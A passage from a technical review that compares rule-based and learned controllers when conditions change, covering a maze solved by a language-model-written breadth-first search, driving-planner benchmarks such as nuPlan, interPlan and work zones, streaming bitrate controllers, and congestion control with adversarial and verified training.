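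This fits the racing and Karel results well. In parking, a network could in principle represent the same solution as the state machine, and Rajabpour and colleagues point out that even a decision tree could, if it received the last action as an input. But in the 2025 experiments the search never found a network that solved the task reliably, so being able to represent a solution was of little use.

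### A maze that requires memory

Rajabpour and colleagues propose harder test problems in which a controller needs to keep an organised record of where it has been. Their example is a sparse maze with corridors two cells wide, where Karel can't rely on following a wall because it doesn't always have one beside it. They trained on 20×20 mazes and tested on 100×100 mazes. A recurrent network reached the goal in about a tenth of attempts on both sizes, averaged over 30 training runs, so it hadn't learned even the small maze.

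They found a program with FunSearch, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a function and a computer scores each version by running it. After 21 rounds, the model had written a breadth-first search in Python. This standard algorithm keeps a queue of cells to explore, which at first contains only the starting cell. It takes the cell at the front of the queue, adds any open neighbours it hasn't seen before to the back, and repeats. It therefore explores cells in order of their distance from the start, so the first route it finds to the goal is a shortest one. The procedure doesn't depend on the size of the maze, and the program scored 1.00 on both sizes. Language models have since written controllers for Atari games and robots too.

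This was a single run of FunSearch, and a more serious problem with the comparison is that the program had much more information than the network. Rajabpour and colleagues present the task as one in which the controller senses only nearby cells, and the network's inputs seem to have been limited in that way. But the instructions to the language model explained how to read the positions of all the walls and the goal, and the program plans the whole route on this map before Karel moves. Its breadth-first search jumps between cells that may be far apart, as Rajabpour and colleagues acknowledge, and a robot that saw only its surroundings would have to walk back and forth between them. They criticise earlier work for the same kind of difference in information.

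The experiment also doesn't separate the form of a solution from its author as well as the others do. Breadth-first search is a textbook algorithm that people devised, and the language model had almost certainly seen many copies of it in training. The earlier methods had to build their programs from rewards or from a network's behaviour, in a language that people had designed.

A fairer test would either give the network the map too, or let the program see only the neighbouring cells, so that the program had to build its own map as it walked.

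## Do rule-based or learned driving planners cope better with unfamiliar roads?

Self-driving research allows a fairer comparison than the maze, because rule-based and learned planners usually have access to the same map. A planner is the controller that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. It receives the map, a route, and the positions and speeds of everything nearby, and a simpler controller then steers the car along the chosen path. Unlike the TORCS races, these tests also depend on how the simulator makes other drivers behave, and changing that behaviour can change which kind of planner performs better.

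### How researchers score a planner

Most of the comparisons use nuPlan, a data set and simulator that Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards learning-based planning*. The data set contains 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each test recreates a 15-second recorded scene, in which the planner drives in a closed loop. The planner gets the exact positions of other road users, so the test leaves out perception errors.

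The score for a scene has the form

score = (C · A · D · M) × (5·T + 5·P + 4·S + 2·K) / 16

The first four factors are penalties for causing a collision (C), leaving the road (A), driving on the wrong side (D) and hardly moving (M). Each is 1 if nothing went wrong and can drop to 0, which makes the whole score 0. The rest is a weighted average of scores for keeping a safe time gap (T), progress along the route (P), obeying the speed limit (S) and comfort (K). A car that makes only 80% of the expected progress but otherwise drives perfectly gets (5 + 4 + 4 + 2)/16 = 0.94, which papers report as 94, but it gets 0 if it also leaves the road.

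The simulator can replay the other cars' recorded movements regardless of what the tested car does ("non-reactive" traffic). It can also simulate reactive traffic, in which the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule from 2000 for keeping a safe distance.

### A planner made of rules

IDM sets a car's acceleration to

a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car in front and s\* the gap it wants. The exponent δ determines how soon the car eases off as it nears the target speed. Take a = 1 m/s², δ = 4, a speed of 10 m/s, a target of 15 m/s and a desired gap of 20 metres. With a gap of 40 metres, the car accelerates at 0.55 m/s². At 20 metres it brakes gently, at 0.2 m/s², and at 10 metres it brakes hard, at 3.2 m/s².

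The rule sets only the speed, so an IDM planner follows the centre of its lane. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built a better planner around it, called PDM-Closed:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their centre line.
2. It predicts that everybody else will continue at their current speed and in their current direction.
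3. It uses IDM to generate 15 proposals, combining five target speeds with three positions: on the centre line, one metre to the left and one metre to the right.
4. It simulates each proposal over four seconds and scores the result.
5. It chooses the proposal with the best score, but makes an emergency stop if it expects a collision within two seconds.

PDM-Closed resembles model predictive control (MPC), but it chooses among 15 candidates instead of running a full optimisation. It simulates the car with the same equations as nuPlan, and its scoring closely resembles nuPlan's. A planner on a real road would have neither advantage.

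### The surprise of 2023

Dauner and colleagues tested planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenes that the learned ones had not trained on. The table also gives an open-loop score, which measures how closely a planner's proposed path matches the human driver's.

| Planner | Reactive traffic | Replayed traffic | Open-loop match |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
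| PlanCNN (learned) | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 50 | 53 | 82 |

Even plain IDM drove better than the best learned planner, although the learned planners were much better at predicting the human driver's path. All three learned planners were trained to imitate recordings, which leaves them open to compounding error. A hybrid of PDM-Closed and a learned predictor won the 2023 nuPlan competition. But its learned part changed only the portion of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the car's steering controller did not use, so it improved the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

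Many papers had justified learned planners by claiming that rules generalise badly, and this result was a good reason to doubt that claim. The result was weaker evidence about unfamiliar roads, because the test scenes came from the same data set as the training scenes. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test new towns or new types of scene.

Learned planners have since nearly caught up on these ordinary scenes. The planner in *CaRL* (2025), trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, scored 90.6 with reactive traffic and 91.3 with replayed traffic, slightly below PDM-Closed in both.

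### Rare scenes and a planner that can't change lanes

PDM-Closed never changes lanes, and it could score so well only because ordinary nuPlan scenes rarely require a lane change. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) therefore built interPlan in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*. They edited nuPlan scenes to include roadworks, crashed cars, parked vehicles and pedestrians stepping into the road, or moved the goal to another lane. The first version had 80 scenes, and the learned planners had trained only on normal nuPlan data.

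PDM-Closed still scored highest among the existing planners, but only 42. IDM scored 31 and the best two learned planners 25. In the 30 lane-change scenes, PDM-Closed scored about 62 but never reached the goal lane. It earned those points by driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. The learned planners reached the goal lane in 17% to 40% of these scenes, but most of them often collided or left the road.

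PDM-Closed did best at squeezing past parked vehicles, scoring 74, because its proposals include paths one metre to either side. When a crash blocked the lane, it scored 0. For pedestrians stepping into the road, it did worse than plain IDM (48 against 66), partly because it compared speeds over only two seconds, too short a horizon to avoid some collisions. These results suggest that the rules worked in new situations where the designers had happened to include a useful option. They also show how well a planner can score without finishing its task when the scoring emphasises safety.

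### Work zones in 17 cities

Hallgarten and colleagues had to invent their rare scenes, whereas Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *Dash2Sim*, reconstructed real work zones from dashboard-camera videos recorded in 17 US cities. To check each reconstruction, they replayed the human driver's path in the simulator and kept the scene if that path scored above 90. This left 2,201 scenes for testing planners trained on ordinary nuPlan driving.

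The rule about leaving the road was also tightened. Only the lane segments that the human driver used counted as road, because cones and barriers often guide traffic out of its usual lane.

The table compares these scores with earlier ones for ordinary scenes, listed in *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026). Pluto is a learned planner that proposes several paths. Its hybrid version also scores those paths using rules like those in PDM-Closed.

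| Planner | Ordinary scenes, IDM traffic | Work zones, IDM traffic | Work zones, replayed traffic | Work zones, no moving traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 77.1 | 18.0 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 82.8 | 31.3 | 24.0 | 32.2 |
| Pluto (learned) | 80.0 | 40.3 | 32.7 | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Pluto (hybrid) | 87.0 | 59.7 | 57.5 | 62.2 |

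On unfamiliar roads, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed and the hybrid version of Pluto did clearly better than the learned planners, though none did well. With IDM traffic, PDM-Closed kept 58% of its ordinary score and the Pluto hybrid kept 69%, while the learned planners kept between 23% (PlanTF) and 50% (the learned version of Pluto). However, learned Pluto lost 40 points and PDM-Closed lost 38, so much of the gap between those two already existed on ordinary roads.

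The planners failed in different ways. With replayed traffic, Diffusion Planner collided in 52% of scenes. PlanTF collided in only 4%, mainly because it hardly moved. PDM-Closed collided in 2% but left the permitted lanes in 27%, usually because it followed its mapped lane where the cones marked a different path. When every mapped lane counted as permitted, it left them in only 9% of scenes. All the planners had trouble with the lane changes that work zones require.

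Rules may not explain the whole gap. The simulator still used nuPlan's scoring, which PDM-Closed resembles. The maps came from OpenStreetMap, a public source less precise than the maps the learned planners had trained on, so these planners had to handle a new kind of map as well as new roads. PlanTF's input may also have left out the cones. *RAD-LAD* describes the original PlanTF as taking in only moving road users, and reports that adding static objects such as cones and barriers raised an enlarged version's score on difficult nuPlan scenes from 59.7 to 68.5. If the work-zone test used the original version, some of PlanTF's failure was due to the choice of inputs, as in the Karel tasks.

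Ghosh and colleagues retrained PlanTF on work-zone scenes from a growing number of cities. Scenes from a single city improved its score across all 17, and ten cities gave most of the total gain. With all the cities, PlanTF scored about the same as Diffusion Planner did without work-zone training, which is still less than half of PDM-Closed's score.

### Can the simulated traffic decide the winner?

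Another study seems to support the opposite conclusion. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM traffic with cars driven by a diffusion model, a neural network trained to generate movements like those in the recordings. The network controlled only the cars most likely to interact with the tested car, and the rest repeated their recorded movements.

This reversed the ranking on a set of hard nuPlan scenes. The table's scores for IDM and learned traffic come from Peng and colleagues. The two planners' replay scores come from Look (2026), *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, and the human recording's replay score comes from the *Dash2Sim* paper.

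| Hard scenes | IDM traffic | Learned traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 | 65.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 | – |
| Human driver's recorded path | 68.8 | 85.9 | 85 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners may have benefited from the simplicity of IDM traffic, and that their own benchmark is fairer. The first claim is plausible because IDM cars stay on the centre line and brake for whatever is ahead, and PDM-Closed builds all its proposals from the same rule. IDM traffic can also be unrealistic. Hallgarten and colleagues found that IDM cars do not react to cars in the next lane, even just before the lanes merge.

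The replay scores suggest a further explanation, which the papers don't give in full. Both planners and the human recording score almost the same in learned traffic as in plain replay, so learned traffic seems to behave much like recorded traffic, and IDM traffic differs from both. Imitation planners trained on recordings, so IDM traffic was a distribution shift for them, and the *CaRL* paper notes that they have difficulty adapting to it. Replacing IDM with learned traffic probably removes that shift. If so, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner score higher because the conditions are more familiar, and their higher scores don't show that they cope well with unfamiliar ones.

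Simulated traffic can favour a planner that resembles it, whether both use the same rule or both learned from the same recordings. The size of the advantage from shared recordings is uncertain, because traffic based on recorded human behaviour is also a more realistic test. A planner that does well only among IDM cars would be of little use on a real road.

The choice of scenes also lowers PDM-Closed's score on the hard set, because researchers assembled that set from scenes in which it did badly. On randomly chosen scenes, PDM-Closed led Diffusion Planner by 91.6 to 83.2 with IDM traffic and still led by 90.6 to 88.5 with learned traffic.

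In the work zones, PDM-Closed beat all the learned planners both with replayed traffic and when the researchers removed every moving road user, so traffic can't explain that result in the same way. The two studies also changed different things. The hard nuPlan scenes contain difficult moments in the cities where the learned planners trained, while the work zones combine new cities with temporary layouts that contradict the map. Most likely, learned planners now handle difficult human traffic on familiar roads better than PDM-Closed does, but their performance drops more when the road layout changes. Running the work-zone scenes with learned traffic would test this directly.

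### Teaching the rules to change lanes

PDM-Closed's failure to change lanes was a known fault in readable code, so programmers could repair it. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh and colleagues rewrote PDM-Closed as a planner called RAD. The old code searched for paths only at the first step of a run, and a programmer had left a comment next to that line about finding other conditions for searching again. RAD searches at every step, starting from the car's current position.

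It also adds the centre lines of neighbouring lanes, including those for oncoming traffic, and gives credit for ending closer to the goal. It reduces the penalties for leaving the lane or driving on the wrong side when something blocks the road, so the car can go round.

RAD scored 72 on interPlan, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed. It also scored higher on the hard nuPlan scenes (80.5, up from 75.2) and about the same on ordinary scenes (92.3, up from 92.1), so the new abilities did not make everyday driving worse. The best learned planner in the paper, a small language model called LAD that also produces driving plans, scored 40 on interPlan. LAD and RAD combined scored 74.

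This is good evidence that people can repair a rule-based planner, and that some scenes were hard only because the old planner lacked a basic manoeuvre. It doesn't show that a rule-based planner can be reused unchanged, because the researchers knew which scenes had defeated PDM-Closed and added the missing abilities. They don't report how many hours this took. RAD is also only partly hand-written. Besides its rule-based proposals, it considers a set of paths that a computer made by grouping human drives in the training data.

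Other researchers have tried to add the missing manoeuvres with a learned planner. *SAH-Drive* (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses PDM-Closed for routine driving and switches to a diffusion model when the rule-based planner scores badly or the car gets stuck. *Mosaic* (2026), which combines rule-based and learned planners, scored 54.1 on interPlan, about 27% higher than PDM-Closed but well below RAD.

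### Planning from imperfect vision

All these planners received the exact positions of other road users. Rule-based planners might cope worse if they had to rely on what a neural network detects in camera images, and Look tested this in November 2026. He replaced only the planner in UniAD, a network that detects objects, predicts their movements and plans a path. He tried sixteen textbook planners in its place, each combining a standard way to find a path with a standard way to choose the movement along it.

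The test used 436 scenes in HUGSIM, a simulator that generates camera images from reconstructed real drives and adds other cars. Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own, and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, against 32.0 for UniAD's planner. It searched for a path that the car could physically follow and then optimised the movement. Look had tuned the textbook planners on another data set and made no adjustments for HUGSIM. WA-JEPA, the best learned system tested on the same scenes, scored 44.9, but it also used its own perception.

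The best textbook planner improved most on UniAD's planner where the textbook rules suited the problem. It hit a stationary car in 13 of 80 scenes, while UniAD's planner did so in 31. It did no better than UniAD's planner against cars that steered towards the tested car, because it relied on UniAD's predictions, which didn't anticipate the turn.

A rough check using Look's results suggests that the textbook planner has this advantage everywhere, not mainly in unfamiliar places. On scenes reconstructed from nuScenes, the data set UniAD had trained on, the textbook planner gained 11.9 points over UniAD's planner. On scenes from three other data sets, it gained 12.7, 10.8 and 6.5. If the rules had mainly been better at carrying over to new places, the gain should have been smallest on nuScenes. However, the added cars and artificial images made even the nuScenes scenes somewhat unfamiliar.

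### Driverless cars on real roads

Cars already in use have trouble with unfamiliar layouts too. Ghosh and colleagues collected public reports from 2022 to 2026 of work-zone failures by driverless cars and cars with driver assistance. Cars drove into wet concrete, failed to stop for workers directing traffic and merged into oncoming traffic. They also cite a May 2026 news story reporting that Waymo had halted freeway rides after its robotaxis struggled in construction zones.

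These reports can't show whether rule-based or learned planners cope better, because they don't separate planning errors from perception errors or compare different kinds of planner in the same car. The researchers also caution that their collection isn't representative, since a company with more cars on the road has more chances to fail. It remains unknown whether a planner's score on the simulated work zones predicts how it would drive through a real one.

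## Do learned or hand-written rules cope better with changing network conditions?

A computer sending data over the internet has much less information than the driving planners, which had the exact position of everyone else on the road. It can't directly observe how fast the connection is or who else is using it, and both can change within a second. Researchers can still test controllers for this job on real users, because the worst outcome is usually a frozen video.

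### A randomised trial with real viewers

Streaming services cut each video into chunks of a few seconds and compress each chunk into several versions of different sizes. A controller picks which version of the next chunk to send. Chunks that have arrived wait in a buffer until they are played. Larger versions look better but take longer to arrive, and playback stalls if the buffer is empty.

*Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) compared five controllers on Puffer, a Stanford website that streams live American television for free. The site assigned each visit to a controller at random, without telling the viewer which one. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, about 13 years of viewing.

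BBA is a simple hand-written rule that allows larger chunks when the buffer is fuller. MPC-HM uses model predictive control (MPC) and predicts the connection's speed from an average of the last five measurements. RobustMPC-HM is a more cautious version. Pensieve is a neural policy trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Fugu plans the same way as MPC-HM, but a neural network makes the predictions.

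| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB, higher is better) | Change in quality between chunks (dB, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu (hybrid) | 0.13% | 16.64 | 0.74 |
| MPC-HM (hand-written) | 0.22% | 16.61 | 0.79 |
| BBA (hand-written) | 0.19% | 16.56 | 1.11 |
| Pensieve (learned) | 0.17% | 16.26 | 1.05 |
| RobustMPC-HM (hand-written) | 0.12% | 16.01 | 0.98 |

Pensieve's developers had reported that it beat BBA and both MPC controllers, but on Puffer it had worse picture quality than BBA and only slightly fewer stalls. The difference in stalls may be chance, since the margin of error on each controller's figure was 13% to 21% of its value. Some of the gap in picture quality may be because Pensieve maximised the amount of data per second, while the other four controllers had information about how good each version looked.

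An unrealistic simulator could also explain the result, so the researchers retrained Pensieve on connection speeds recorded on Puffer. It improved but still did significantly worse than BBA. A recording shows the speed a connection had, but not how the network would have responded to different choices, so even a simulator built from real recordings leaves a lot out.

Fugu beat BBA on all three measures. Only RobustMPC-HM stalled less, and it had the worst picture. For each version of a chunk, Fugu's network predicts how likely each possible arrival time is. The planner then looks five chunks ahead for the choices with the highest expected score, where each chunk scores

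quality − |change in quality| − 100 · (seconds stalled)

Suppose the last chunk had a quality of 15 and the buffer holds 4 seconds of video. A small version with a quality of 14 will arrive in 1 second. A large one with a quality of 17 will probably take 2 seconds, but has a 5% chance of taking 6, which would stall playback for 2 seconds. For this chunk alone, the small version scores 14 − 1 = 13 and the large one 17 − 2 − 100·0.05·2 = 5, so the planner picks the small one. If the neural network predicted only the most likely time, the large version would score 15 and the planner would pick it instead. When the researchers tested a version of Fugu that used a single predicted time, viewers spent five times as large a share of their time waiting.

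A predictor is also easier to train on live data than a neural policy that makes the decisions. Each chunk's true arrival time is known within seconds, so no simulator is needed. The researchers retrained Fugu's network every day on the previous two weeks of Puffer data, but versions up to 11 months old did about as well. The network did have to be trained on the real network, though. A version of Fugu with the same planner but trained on an emulated network did much worse on Puffer than any of the other controllers.

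Even a controller trained on data from a real network may not work as well on another one. *Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) tested four controllers on servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai, with 11,156 paid viewers from 93 countries. Two newer neural policies, Maguro and Unagi, were trained in simulation on Puffer recordings and did better than Fugu on Puffer. On the new servers, they stalled about 3.7 times as much as Fugu. BBA, which came last on Puffer, matched Fugu on stalls but had a worse picture. These results are preliminary. The average visit lasted less than three minutes, and only 20 of the 510 hours of viewing came from the Mumbai server.

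### Sending without seeing the network

The streaming controller decides what to send, and a second controller on the sending computer handles congestion control, which means deciding how fast to send it.

The sender splits the data into packets, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. The round-trip time is the time between sending a packet and getting its acknowledgement. When packets reach a link faster than it can carry them, they queue in a buffer, which increases the round-trip time. Once the buffer is full, further packets are lost. The sender can therefore use delay and loss as signs of congestion, but a longer route can also increase delay, and a weak radio signal can also cause loss.

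Most controllers set a window, which is the amount of data that can be in transit without an acknowledgement. For example, a link that carries 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), with a round-trip time of 80 milliseconds (ms) when nothing is queueing, can carry 100 · 0.08 = 8 megabits, or 1 megabyte, in one round trip. A smaller window leaves the link idle part of the time. With a window of 1.5 megabytes, the extra half megabyte sits in the buffer and adds 40 ms to every round trip. If two connections, or flows, share the link, their windows should add up to 1 megabyte. A fair split gives each flow half of the bandwidth, although neither has direct information about the other.

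Cubic is a widely used hand-written controller that reacts to lost packets. It enlarges the window until it detects a loss, then shrinks it and grows it again along a cubic curve. The curve flattens near the window size at which the loss occurred and steepens beyond it. Cubic tends to fill buffers of any size, which adds delay.

BBR, also hand-written, estimates the link's speed and what the round-trip time would be with no queue. It multiplies the two to get the right amount of data to have in transit, which is 1 megabyte in the example. Occasionally it briefly sends less so that its own queue drains and it can measure the round-trip time again.

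Orca adds a neural network to Cubic. As Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) explain in *C3*, Cubic adjusts the window with each acknowledgement, and at longer intervals the network rescales it:

window = 2^(2a) · (Cubic's window)

Orca's neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which scales Cubic's window to between a quarter and four times its size. It learns through reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises with the amount of data delivered and falls with loss and delay. Canopy, which Yang and colleagues first called C3, is a version of Orca with formal verification built into its training.

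Sage learns from recordings of existing controllers, including Cubic and an earlier version of BBR. Some recordings contain a single flow on a changing network, and others contain a flow competing with Cubic. Astraea trains several flows together by reinforcement learning and was the first of these learned controllers to include fairness in its reward.

### Outside the training range

In *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025) tested three learned controllers (Orca, Sage and Astraea) against two hand-written ones (Cubic and BBRv3). They analysed 6,270 flows over 404 hours on an emulated network. They used the learned controllers as released, so the study tested reuse without modification.

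In the fairness tests, two flows with the same controller shared a 100 Mbit/s link. The researchers divided the slower flow's rate by the faster one's, so 1 means an equal split. They repeated the test with buffers that could hold 0.2, 1 and 4 times the data the link carries in one round trip.

Astraea was trained on round-trip times of 10 to 140 ms. It was consistently fair within that range but became less fair from 160 to 200 ms. When four Astraea flows shared a link at 200 ms, they quickly settled into a very uneven split, with the first flow to start keeping much more than its share. Astraea was also less fair on links outside its training range of 40 to 100 Mbit/s.

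Astraea did carry over in other ways. It still made good use of the available bandwidth far outside its training range. It also remained the fairest controller when only one of two competing flows had a long round trip. Astraea shared bandwidth reasonably when one flow had to cross three congested links, a layout that was not in its training.

Sage was mostly fair when both flows had the same round-trip time, but it was less fair and its results varied a lot from run to run with the smallest buffer, which was outside its training range. Even within that range, it could take a long time to settle, in one case 110 seconds.

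With the middle buffer size, one flow regularly took more than twice as much bandwidth as the other even under ordinary conditions, so changed conditions weren't the main cause of Orca's unfairness. Orca's developers had expected it to inherit fairness from Cubic, but nothing in its reward measures fairness.

Cubic was fair when both flows had the same round-trip time, though it took longer to reach an even split with large buffers. It was unfair when the round-trip times differed, a known weakness.

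A controller may also have to share a link with other kinds of controller. With the smallest buffer, a single Orca flow left competing Cubic flows with almost no bandwidth, and an Astraea flow took at least ten times as much as each Cubic flow. With larger buffers, Astraea lost bandwidth to Cubic instead, in some cases almost all of it, because Cubic fills the buffer, which adds delay, and Astraea's reward penalises delay.

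### When the route gets longer

In another test, a single flow ran for 300 seconds while the researchers changed the link every 10 seconds, choosing its speed at random from 1 to 100 Mbit/s and its round-trip time from 20 to 200 ms. Over 50 runs, Cubic used the most bandwidth and BBRv3 came close. All three neural policies did much worse. Astraea used less than half of the available bandwidth, and Sage did worst.

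The likely reason is that these controllers compare current conditions with the shortest round trip or highest speed they have measured, and these values can go out of date. Suppose a 50 Mbit/s link has a round trip of 40 ms, so the right window is 0.25 megabytes. If the traffic moves to a longer route with a round trip of 160 ms, the right window becomes 1 megabyte, and the old one uses only a quarter of the link's capacity. But a controller that still uses 40 ms as its baseline treats the extra 120 ms as queueing delay, so it may shrink the window. Cubic does not respond to delay, so it keeps enlarging the window because it detects no losses.

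None of the three had trained on runs in which the round-trip time changed, so training never penalized them for relying on the old baseline. This lack of variation had the same effect as the constant temperature in Thompson's circuit experiment.

This result partly reversed when the researchers kept the round-trip time at 100 ms but made the link lose up to 5% of packets at random. The learned controllers did slightly better than before, but Cubic did very badly because it treats every loss as congestion.

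BBRv3 also collapsed in this test. Its rules tolerate losses of up to 2%, and the average here was higher. It had several other failures:

- With a large buffer, two BBRv3 flows often shared the link unevenly. The second flow sometimes ended its start-up phase too soon, with an estimate of the link's speed that was far too low.
- When two BBRv3 flows had different round-trip times and a medium-sized buffer, the one with the longer round trip left the other with very little.
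- It took much more than its share from Cubic when the buffer was small or medium-sized.
- It tended to overestimate the link's speed, which left a lasting queue.

These failures of hand-written code occur under conditions common on the internet. Mazilu and colleagues traced several of them to a particular rule or threshold, which they couldn't do for the neural policies. That should make BBRv3 easier to repair.

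Learned controllers can also avoid some of these problems with better-chosen inputs. Mazilu and colleagues describe a newer controller, Jury, whose neural network receives only relative changes in delay and the rate of loss, not the link's speed. The network outputs a range, and a hand-written step picks the final adjustment from it. Jury's developers report that it stays fair in conditions far outside those it was trained on. Mazilu and colleagues couldn't test this because the code wasn't available.

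### An adversary that controls the bandwidth

Half a year later, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *CCLab*, that learned controllers are generally more robust than hand-written ones. They used reinforcement learning to train an adversary that changes a link's speed while a controller runs. The adversary earns reward by lowering utilisation, the share of the available bandwidth that the controller uses.

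Without constraints, the adversary switched the speed between 1 and 96 Mbit/s, which is unrealistic and would defeat any controller. Chen and colleagues therefore limited how much the speed could change on average from one step to the next. They also penalised the adversary if the queueing delay fell below its normal level. Without this penalty, a controller could appear to fail when it had only traded some speed for shorter queues.

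They trained one adversary against each of six controllers, kept the most damaging sequence of speeds from each, and ran all six controllers on all six sequences. For comparison, they also used random speeds within the same limits. The table gives utilisation in per cent. The last column is an average calculated from their results.

| Controller | Random speeds | Most damaging sequence | Drop in points | Average over the six sequences |
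|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (hybrid) | 89.7 | 82.7 | 7 | 86 |
| Orca (hybrid) | 95.6 | 83.5 | 12 | 88 |
| TCP Vegas (hand-written) | 65.2 | 48.4 | 17 | 54 |
| TCP Illinois (hand-written) | 98.7 | 80.3 | 18 | 88 |
| Cubic (hand-written) | 94.5 | 75.7 | 19 | 84 |
| TCP LP (hand-written) | 85.6 | 56.0 | 30 | 73 |

Canopy and Orca had the smallest drops in performance, but the ranking is less clear on individual sequences. On the one designed to defeat Orca, Cubic used 95% of the bandwidth and Orca used 85%. Illinois, which reacts to both loss and delay, did about as well as Orca on average. TCP LP had the largest drop, but it is meant for background transfers that give way to other traffic, so it backs off at the first sign of a queue. The test didn't include BBR.

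Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers Orca and Canopy changed the window far more sharply than the hand-written controllers did. They had expected the learned controllers to change it more smoothly and to have an advantage as a result. In the example they plotted, Orca's window rose and fell with the available bandwidth, while Cubic's followed it only loosely.

### Why the two studies disagree

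The studies changed different network conditions. Mazilu and colleagues varied the round-trip time and the buffer size, often beyond the learned controllers' training ranges. Chen and colleagues varied the link's speed but kept its delay at 10 ms and its buffer at twice what the link carries in a round trip. That delay and buffer were within the training conditions of Canopy, which Yang and colleagues had trained on minimum round-trip times of 4 to 400 ms with buffers set by the same rule. Canopy's training links had constant speeds, so the changing speed was new, but most of the speeds were within its training range.

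The two groups also measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured how well a single flow used the link, while Mazilu and colleagues put much of their effort into fairness between flows. Both results for Orca can be right, because it can follow the bandwidth closely and still take more than its share.

This doesn't explain everything, because Orca also did badly when Mazilu and colleagues measured how well a single flow kept up with changes. In that test the speed and the round-trip time changed together. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues altered the minimum round-trip time that a controller received by up to 50%. Utilisation fell by about 3 points for Canopy, 8 for Orca, 10 for Vegas and 15 for BBR. But a change of route can cause a much larger error than that. If the round-trip time goes from 20 to 200 ms, the old minimum is wrong by a factor of ten. Chen and colleagues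 expect changes in link delay to matter less than changes in bandwidth and leave them to future work. Mazilu and colleagues' results suggest that delay matters a great deal, and giving the adversary control of it would test this directly.

Both learned controllers in CCLab are hybrids built on Cubic, and the study didn't include Sage or Astraea. It therefore shows that Cubic with a learned adjustment lost less than Cubic alone, which is weaker evidence for learned controllers in general. Fugu and some of the driving planners also did well by combining learned and hand-written rules. *CCA Reimagined* (2026) tested another hybrid, in which a language model sets the window only during gradual growth. On recorded wireless connections, its delays were 17% to 30% shorter than those of standard hand-written controllers. They were 9% longer than those of BBR, but BBR delivered much less data.

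Including a hand-written part does not guarantee that a controller will cope with changing conditions, however. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, Cubic calculated a window of more than 100 packets, but Orca's neural network repeatedly cut it to below 50, which left much of the link idle for a long time. Orca's network can change Cubic's window by a factor of four, whereas errors in Fugu's network can only give the planner wrong arrival times.

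### Building verification into training

Canopy's training is meant to prevent mistakes of this kind. The designer first writes down a property that the controller should have. One such property is that the window must not grow if the queueing delay has been high for several steps, and must not shrink if the delay has been low. Another is that an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

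A test can check such a property only for particular delays. Canopy's verifier instead feeds a whole range of delays through the neural network and works out a range that contains every possible output. Take a tiny network that computes

a = 0.5 − d1 + 0.2·d2

from the last two delays, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that "high" means 0.75 or more. The lowest output, with d1 = 1 and d2 = 0.75, is −0.35. The highest, with d1 = 0.75 and d2 = 1, is −0.05. If Cubic proposes to leave the window as it is, the new window will be between 62% and 93% of the old one. This proves that the window can't grow at any high delay.

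If the last weight were 0.5 instead of 0.2, a would range from −0.125 to 0.25, and the new window would range from 84% to 141% of the old one. The proof would fail, but a simple pass or fail would give the training method little information. The verifier therefore returns the fraction of the range that is allowed, here (100 − 84)/(141 − 84), or 0.28, which reinforcement learning can improve gradually. The training reward is a weighted average of this score and Orca's usual reward, and the best version gives the verifier's score a weight of 0.25.

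In a real neural network with several layers, the calculated range is often wider than the true one, so the verifier may fail to prove a property that holds. Splitting the delays into smaller ranges reduces this problem but takes more computing time. Yang and colleagues used 5 ranges in training and 50 in testing.

On average, the verifier could fully prove that the trained controller followed the rule about growing and shrinking in only 50% to 71% of steps, depending on network type and whether the delay was high or low. For the rule about measurement errors, the figure was 44% to 70%, compared with less than 5% for Orca. Each proof covers a single decision, with the other inputs fixed at their measured values, so it doesn't guarantee good performance over a whole connection. The later paper, *Canopy*, also uses the verifier's score to guide training.

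CCLab gives some idea of whether training with a verifier helps, because Canopy is essentially Orca with a verifier in its training. Against the adversary that controlled the bandwidth, Canopy dropped less than Orca mainly because it started lower, and the two controllers' worst results were almost the same (82.7% and 83.5%). Canopy had a clearer advantage when Chen and colleagues altered the minimum round-trip time, which is closer to the measurement errors that Canopy's training can target. With errors of up to 50%, Canopy used 92% of the bandwidth, compared with 74% for Orca, but its average queueing delay was 22 ms, compared with 4 ms for Orca.

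## Which copes better when the physics changes, in walking robots and buildings?

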